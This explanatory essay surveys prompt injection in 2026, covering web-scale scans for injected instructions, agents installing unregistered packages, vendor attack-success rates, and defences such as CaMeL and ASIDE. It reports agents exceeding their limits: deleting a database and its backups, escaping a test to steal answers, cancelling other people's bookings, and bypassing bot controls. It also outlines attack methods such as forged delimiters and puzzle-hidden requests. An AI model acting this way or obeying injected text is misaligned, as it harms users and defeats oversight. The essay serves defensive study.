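In April 2026 Google published the findings of a search for prompt injection in Common Crawl, a web archive that adds two to three billion pages a month. Google's researchers looked for familiar prompt injection phrases, used the company's Gemini model to judge whether each was out of place on its page, and then reviewed the results by hand. Most of the initial matches were harmless, often because the page was an article about prompt injection.

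Many of the real injections were pranks, such as telling an assistant to change its tone. Some site owners wanted AI summaries to include extra context or promote their business. Others tried to keep agents away, in one case by sending them to a page that never finished loading. A small number of injections were meant to steal data, and several were meant to delete the files on a user's machine. Google considered these crude and saw little sign of the advanced methods researchers had published in 2025.

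Malicious injections rose by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026, and Google expected them to become more common and more sophisticated. Google did not say how many there were, so the increase could be from a very small number. The archive also leaves out most social media. A scan of public pages cannot find attacks sent by email, calendar or shared document, which most of the best-known demonstrations used.

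*Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (2026) reports about 15,300 confirmed injections in 1.2 billion web addresses, or roughly one in 78,000. It calls the practice widespread, but a few reusable templates account for 95% of the cases, and it describes the injections partly as a new way for websites to respond to AI agents.

The security company Forcepoint also found the same templates on several sites and took this as evidence of organised tooling, according to Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild*. Neither Forcepoint nor Google found a sophisticated, coordinated campaign. Shared templates don't necessarily mean organised crime, since Google found one elaborate injection that seemed to come from commercial software for improving search rankings. All these scans count attempts and don't measure how many agents followed the instructions.

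### Coding agents and unowned packages

A study from August 2026 recorded what agents did on real company networks. Researchers at an Israeli startup examined 8,265 files called llms.txt or llms-full.txt, which websites publish to help AI systems read their content. Schneier reported in *AI Coding Agents Are Installing Unknown/Untrusted Code on Corporate Networks* (2026) that 120 of the files pointed to software packages or web domains that nobody had registered.

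The researchers registered a handful of the names and put up harmless packages that would contact their server when a computer ran them. A machine at a Fortune 500 company contacted it within an hour, followed by a few dozen more at other large companies and startups. Records of which program had started each installation showed that coding agents were involved, including Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's Codex. Schneier predicted that "this kind of thing will be exploited."

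The instruction came from a company's own documentation, which was wrong or out of date, according to TechRadar's *Top AI tools including Claude, Codex, and Hermes installed suspicious code*. Because no attacker wrote it, this was not prompt injection as usually defined, a distinction also drawn by Alon Hertz, one of the researchers. The danger comes from whoever later claims the missing name, and a human programmer who followed the same instructions could install the same package.

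The study supports Schneier's broader warning that agents act on text without checking it. Someone could also deliberately inject instructions into such files. Common Crawl's *What is actually inside llms.txt* reports that a small share of llms.txt files contain instructions addressed to the model reading them.

### From hacked AI to AI that hacks

Schneier gave a keynote at DEF CON on 7 August 2026 and published it in November as the essay *AI Doesn't Have to Go Rogue to Break the World* (Schneier, 2026). He distinguished people hacking AI systems, people using AI to hack other systems, and AIs hacking on their own. He said that "the last two matter more than the first", and prompt injection belongs to the first group. He uses "hacking" broadly, to include finding loopholes in tax law. He considered AIs that hack unprompted potentially the most destabilising, partly because nobody might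 notice.

He has not been consistent about which of the other two is worse. In *I Want Better Reporting on AI Genie Behavior*, posted in September, Schneier (2026) wrote that he was "much more worried" about human hackers using AI than about AI acting autonomously. He has not dismissed attacks on AI systems either, since he wrote in November that researchers need to work on all three areas.

Schneier calls it "genie behavior" when an AI completes a task in a way the person giving the instructions did not want, like a genie granting a wish too literally. *AIs as Modern Genies* (Schneier and Raghavan, 2026) gives three examples from that year. An agent doing routine work deleted a company's database and its backups. An OpenAI model escaped from a test and broke into another company to steal the answers. Another agent got its user into a full gym class by working out how to cancel other people's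 bookings.

Schneier objects to calling all such behaviour hacking. The research firm Transluce reported that OpenAI agents looking for statistics had probed an Australian government agency's website for weaknesses, and newspapers said the agents had hacked it. Schneier pointed out that the file they obtained was already public, although the agents had also bypassed the site's controls against bots.

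These incidents don't confirm his predictions about prompt injection, because the essay doesn't describe an outsider planting instructions in any of its three examples, and the agents were working on tasks they had legitimately received. A separate channel for commands would not have saved the company's database, though limits on what the agent could delete might have.

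## Whether prompt injection can be fixed or contained

Developers and researchers have tried to train models to resist prompt injection, to secure the software around them, and to separate instructions from data inside them. Others would manage prompt injection as banks manage fraud, accepting that some attacks will succeed. Schneier has criticised several forms of training and filtering but has praised one design for the surrounding software.

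### Training models to resist

A developer can show a model many attacks during training and reward it for ignoring them. This is attractive because it leaves the model as flexible as before and requires nothing of the user. OpenAI has automated part of this work. Its *GPT-Red* (2026) describes a model trained through self-play to find weaknesses in the company's other models before release. OpenAI built it partly because its latest models already scored near the maximum on the commonly used robustness tests.

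In August 2026, about 0.05% of GPT-Red's direct attacks and 3.77% of its indirect ones succeeded against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, according to TechRepublic's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks*. In October, 0.01% of direct attacks and 2.87% of indirect ones succeeded against its successor, GPT-6 Sol, according to Cross (2026) in *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense*. Direct injection is therefore close to solved on OpenAI's own tests, but indirect injection, which threatens anyone whose agent reads email or web pages, still succeeds about once in 35 attempts.

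According to Anthropic's figures, the success rate of prompt injection depends heavily on the setting and the number of attempts. VentureBeat reported that in February 2026 an attack on Claude Opus 4.6 failed all 200 times in a restricted coding environment. When the model operated a computer through its screen, a single attempt worked 17.8% of the time. By the 200th attempt, the success rate was 78.6%, or 57.1% with Anthropic's additional safeguards.

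Two months later, Claude Mythos Preview did far better. *Section 8*, part of an online summary of Anthropic's system card (the safety report published with a model), reports that a single attack attempt succeeded 0.43% of the time in the same kind of computer use. Attackers breached one of 148 browser environments with Mythos Preview, compared with 80.41% of them with Opus 4.6.

In May, however, Anthropic published new browser results in which 5.9% of individual attempts on Mythos Preview succeeded without safeguards, according to VentureBeat. The rise is most likely due to stronger attacks in the new test, which had 129 environments instead of 148. Counting attempts instead of environments can't explain it, because one successful attempt is enough to breach an environment, and almost no environments were breached in April. In the new test, 31.5% of attempts on the newer Opus 4.8 succeeded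 without safeguards, but only 0.5% succeeded with them.

Researchers call an attack adaptive if the attacker designs or adjusts it using knowledge of the defence. Digital Applied (2026) reports that adaptive attacks on coding agents, with 200 attempts per scenario, succeeded 2.09% of the time against Opus 4.8 and 0.41% against Claude Fable 5, released in June. By contrast, OpenAI's April 2026 system card for GPT-5.5 covered only known attacks, and only on connectors, the links between a model and other services. A low success rate for known attacks is little evidence of how well a model would resist new ones.

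The security company PromptArmor tested newer models in *FrontierBreach*. The company planted attacks in realistic professional tasks, such as analysing a bond portfolio, and based them on attacks its staff had found in real products. An attack counted as successful if it did something serious, such as stealing data or installing ransomware. The results are labelled "k=5", which conventionally means five attempts per case.

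| Model | Attacks that succeeded | Margin of error |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 2.4% | ±2.2 points |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 4.3% | ±2.9 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 7.6% | ±3.8 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 10.0% | ±4.2 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 33.3% | ±6.7 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 50.0% | ±7.1 |
| Grok 4.5 | 91.4% | ±4.0 |

In OpenAI's tests, 3.77% of indirect attacks on GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded. At that rate, five independent attempts would succeed at least once about 17% of the time, so the number of attempts explains only part of the gap between OpenAI's and PromptArmor's results. PromptArmor sells protection against these attacks and looked for ones that work on the best models, which probably raised its figures, though a real attacker would look for them too. Newer models are not always safer. Kimi K3.1 Pro did worse than Kimi K3, at 31.4%.

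The best-known evidence against relying on published success rates is *The Attacker Moves Second*, published in October 2025 by Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, including researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. They designed attacks for each of 12 published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection, most of which had reported attack success rates near zero. Most of the defences failed more than 90% of the time. The study shows that a defence's success against old attacks is weak evidence that it will stop new ones designed to beat it. It doesn't show that the models of late 2026 would do as badly.

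### What a 1% failure rate means

In *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, Willison (2025) argues that "in application security 99% is a failing grade", because an attacker's job is to find the 1% that gets through. He writes that if defences against SQL injection failed 1% of the time, attackers would break into systems in moments.

If each attempt has a 1% chance of success, whatever happened in the others, the chance that 100 attempts all fail is 0.99^100, or about 37%. The chance that at least one succeeds is about 63%. With 500 attempts, it is over 99%.

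Real attempts aren't independent, as the results for Opus 4.6 show. If each attempt had a 17.8% chance of success, ten independent attempts would succeed at least once 86% of the time, but the success rate against Opus 4.6 was only 78.6% after 200 attempts. Presumably some scenarios were easy to attack and others nearly impossible, and repetition doesn't help much with the latter. The formula can also underestimate the risk, because attackers can learn from each failure, and one who finds a message that works can send it to everybody using the same model. But a company that notices the first 20 failures may block the sender before the 21st attempt.

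### Schneier's objections to particular defences

Schneier acknowledged in 2024 that developers were getting better at making models resistant to prompt injection, but he still saw no way to block every attack. In October 2025, he and Raghavan described problems with the usual proposals. If a developer marks off untrusted text with delimiters, attackers will include delimiters in their own text. If the model ranks instructions by source, attackers will claim a high rank for theirs. Adding a second model to check the first will "double the attack surface".

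These objections explain how each defence might fail but not how often. Developers can stop attackers from forging the reserved tokens that mark each part of the input, although Ye and colleagues showed that imitating the style of a trusted source can work nearly as well. Attackers can also claim that their instructions take priority, but GPT-6 Sol's 99.99% suggests that a well-trained model seldom accepts such claims when they are made directly.

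The objection to using a second model as a checker is the weakest as stated. Even a flawed checker can make an attack harder if the attacker has to fool both it and the agent. It helps less if the two models share weaknesses, as Schneier and Raghavan suspect they do. In their view, an AI that checks for tampering depends on the same machinery that an attacker may already have corrupted.

They also argue that a filter can't reject malicious prompts without rejecting legitimate instructions as well. Cryptographers have proved something close to this for filters that use less computing power than the model they protect, and companies usually want a filter to use much less. *Quanta Magazine* reported the work in December 2025 under the headline *Cryptographers Show That AI Protections Will Always Have Holes*. An attacker can hide a harmful request inside a puzzle that the filter doesn't have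 enough computing power to solve, so the filter can't distinguish it from a harmless one. The model can then solve the puzzle and act on the request.

The proof shows that any filter with less computing power than its model will miss some harmful prompts, assuming that certain cryptographic puzzles are as hard as experts believe. It doesn't rule out that a filter with as much computing power as the model could catch them all, and it doesn't show that the model will follow the instructions it decodes. It also doesn't apply to a rule that stops an agent from sending files to strangers, because such a rule can be enforced without interpreting the prompt.

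### Securing the system around the model

Google DeepMind's CaMeL, published in 2025 as *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design*, consists largely of such rules. Its designers assume that an attacker can fool any model that reads untrusted text, and they try to limit what the attacker can achieve by doing so. CaMeL builds on an idea that Willison proposed in April 2023, in which one LLM has tools but never sees untrusted text, and another reads that text but has no tools.

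Willison's account uses the example of a user who asks an assistant to find Bob's address in the last email and send him a reminder about tomorrow's meeting. CaMeL would handle the request as follows:

1. The planning model sees only the user's request. It writes a short program, in a restricted version of the language Python, to fetch the email, find the address and send the reminder.
2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software and not an LLM, runs the program. It fetches the email and labels it as untrusted.
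3. The reading model looks for Bob's address in the email. It can't use tools, and the program accepts only an email address as its answer.
4. The interpreter labels that address as untrusted too, because it came from the email.
5. Before sending anything, the interpreter checks its rules. If the address is one the user already trusts, it sends the reminder. Otherwise it can ask the user.

The labels fix a flaw that the DeepMind team found in Willison's original design. An attacker who could write in the email couldn't change the plan, but could make the reading model return the wrong address. The assistant would then follow the user's plan and send the message to the attacker. CaMeL can't prevent that mistake, but its labels record where the address came from.

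The strongest argument for this approach is that its protection doesn't depend on a model recognising an attack. Willison called CaMeL the first mitigation he had seen that claimed "strong guarantees". The approach may also help privacy, because the reading model can be small enough to run on the user's own computer. The company supplying the larger planning model then never sees the emails.

The designers tested CaMeL on AgentDojo, a set of simulated tasks in areas such as office work, banking and travel. In the June 2025 version of their paper, CaMeL completed 77% of the tasks with its guarantees enforced, while an undefended agent completed 84%. CaMeL also used nearly three times as many tokens, which makes it slower and more expensive.

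Somebody also has to write and update the rules. If the rules are too strict, the system will keep asking for permission until the user approves everything without reading it. The paper says that prompt injection is not fully solved. Willison, after two decades in application security, admitted that he finds security policies hard to think through.

CaMeL also can't stop a stranger's email from producing a false summary, because the plan is unchanged and no data goes to the wrong place. It handles a forged invoice better, because the interpreter would record that the account number came from an untrusted document. But it could only prompt the user for approval, and the user might approve the payment. A planner that can't read a document also can't easily follow the installation steps in it, and people want agents for that kind of job.

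Later designs make similar trade-offs. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, which Willison welcomed in June 2025, describes its patterns as a "trade-off between agent utility and security". In the most restrictive pattern, the model only chooses actions from a fixed list and never sees the results, so text injected into those results cannot reach it.

*CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster and colleagues, 2026) applied the idea to agents that operate a computer through its screen. Such agents are harder to protect because the right click usually depends on what has just appeared there. The planner therefore writes a complete plan in advance, with branches for the different things the agent might see. The system kept up to 57% of the performance of leading models on a standard test. An attacker couldn't add steps to the plan, but could change what was on the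 screen so that the agent followed the wrong branch.

### Whether CaMeL fits Schneier's claim about agents

Schneier wrote in *Applying Security Engineering to Prompt Injection Security* (April 2025) that CaMeL "seems like an important advance". Most of the post quotes a news report, followed by a link to his own essay on data and commands. Four months later he said that no agentic AI system was secure against prompt injection.

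The two statements are compatible if the second was about products people could use, since CaMeL was a research system. They are also compatible if "secure" means secure against every kind of injection, which CaMeL's designers never claimed. But CaMeL does guarantee that injected text can't rewrite the agent's plan, and "zero" doesn't account for partial protection of that kind.

CaMeL fits less well with Schneier and Raghavan's claim in October that "every solution proposed introduces new injection vectors". It uses two models, but the one exposed to attackers has no tools and nobody relies on its judgement. CaMeL also shows that developers can separate data from commands in an agent without separating them in the LLM. However, the agent loses some of its freedom to change its plans after reading something, and Schneier had identified that freedom in 2024 as a large part of what makes LLMs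 useful.

### Building the separation into the model

Other researchers want to keep that freedom by changing the network itself. A model first turns each token into a list of numbers called an embedding. Normally the word "delete" gets the same embedding whether it comes from the developer or from a stranger's email, so the model has to infer its source from the surrounding text.

In *ASIDE*, Zverev and colleagues (2025) gave each token two possible embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent a token inside the model. If the application marks a token as data, the model rotates its embedding by 90 degrees. The application decides which tokens to rotate, so an attacker can't type anything that reverses the rotation. The team trained open models to follow instructions in this form. The models became better at distinguishing instructions from data without becoming noticeably less useful,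 and they resisted more prompt injections even though the training had included no attacks.

ASIDE appeared in March 2025, seven months before Schneier and Raghavan wrote that no mechanism existed to mark which tokens have which privileges. They were right about the models people were using, but ASIDE was already such a mechanism. However, it doesn't enforce the privileges it marks. A database can't execute a value sent through a parameterised query, whereas a model with rotated embeddings has only learned that it usually shouldn't follow instructions in rotated text. An attacker might still find wording that overcomes this training, much as Ye and colleagues overcame ordinary role markers.

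ASIDE's original tests used existing collections of attacks, so they don't show whether it would withstand an adaptive attack. Two of the defences in *The Attacker Moves Second*, StruQ and Meta SecAlign, train a model to ignore instructions in a specially marked data field, and Nasr and colleagues bypassed both. ASIDE might do better because it rotates embeddings, which neither of those defences does, but there is reason for doubt because it also relies on training to make the model treat marked text as data.

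### Managing it like fraud

OpenAI no longer promises a complete fix. In December 2025, in *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks*, it compared the problem to scams and social engineering and called it "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'". Atlas is OpenAI's web browser with a built-in agent, and the company planned to keep finding attacks before criminals did and to make them harder to carry out. The same month, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre published David C's advice to limit an LLM's powers, which rests on a similar doubt that prompt injection can be fully fixed.

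The argument for this position is that companies already treat their employees this way. They keep employing people who fall for phishing emails, but they set spending limits, require a second signature for large payments and insure against some of the losses. An agent that is occasionally tricked could still be worth having if it saves more than it loses.

A reader called Bob made a version of this argument in a May 2024 comment on Schneier's essay about data and commands. Bob asked whether anyone could trust a human assistant, who can also be tricked, and thought that technology only had to appear nearly as good as people. Schneier replied that both kinds of assistant will make mistakes, and that it matters how often they do and "whether they make the same kinds of mistakes". He wrote that people have thousands of years of experience with human mistakes, while AI assistants are new and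 still changing.

This is a stronger objection than saying that agents can be fooled. Fraud controls work partly because people fail in familiar ways. Another commenter, Jay, expected that a human assistant asked to forward three important emails and erase the evidence would at least check with the boss first. An LLM might send them immediately. Human assistants also differ, so a trick that fools one may make the next suspicious, whereas thousands of companies may use copies of the same model. Spending limits that assume only one employee is fooled at a time could be too high if every agent in a company pays the same forged invoice at once.

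A commenter who signs as JonKnowsNothing pointed out that a human assistant who embezzles can go to prison and pay the money back, but an AI system can do neither. Banks can tolerate some fraud because rules determine who bears the loss. If an AI agent follows instructions in a stranger's email, the loss could fall on the user, the company that built the agent or the company that trained the model, and each has an incentive to make one of the others bear it.
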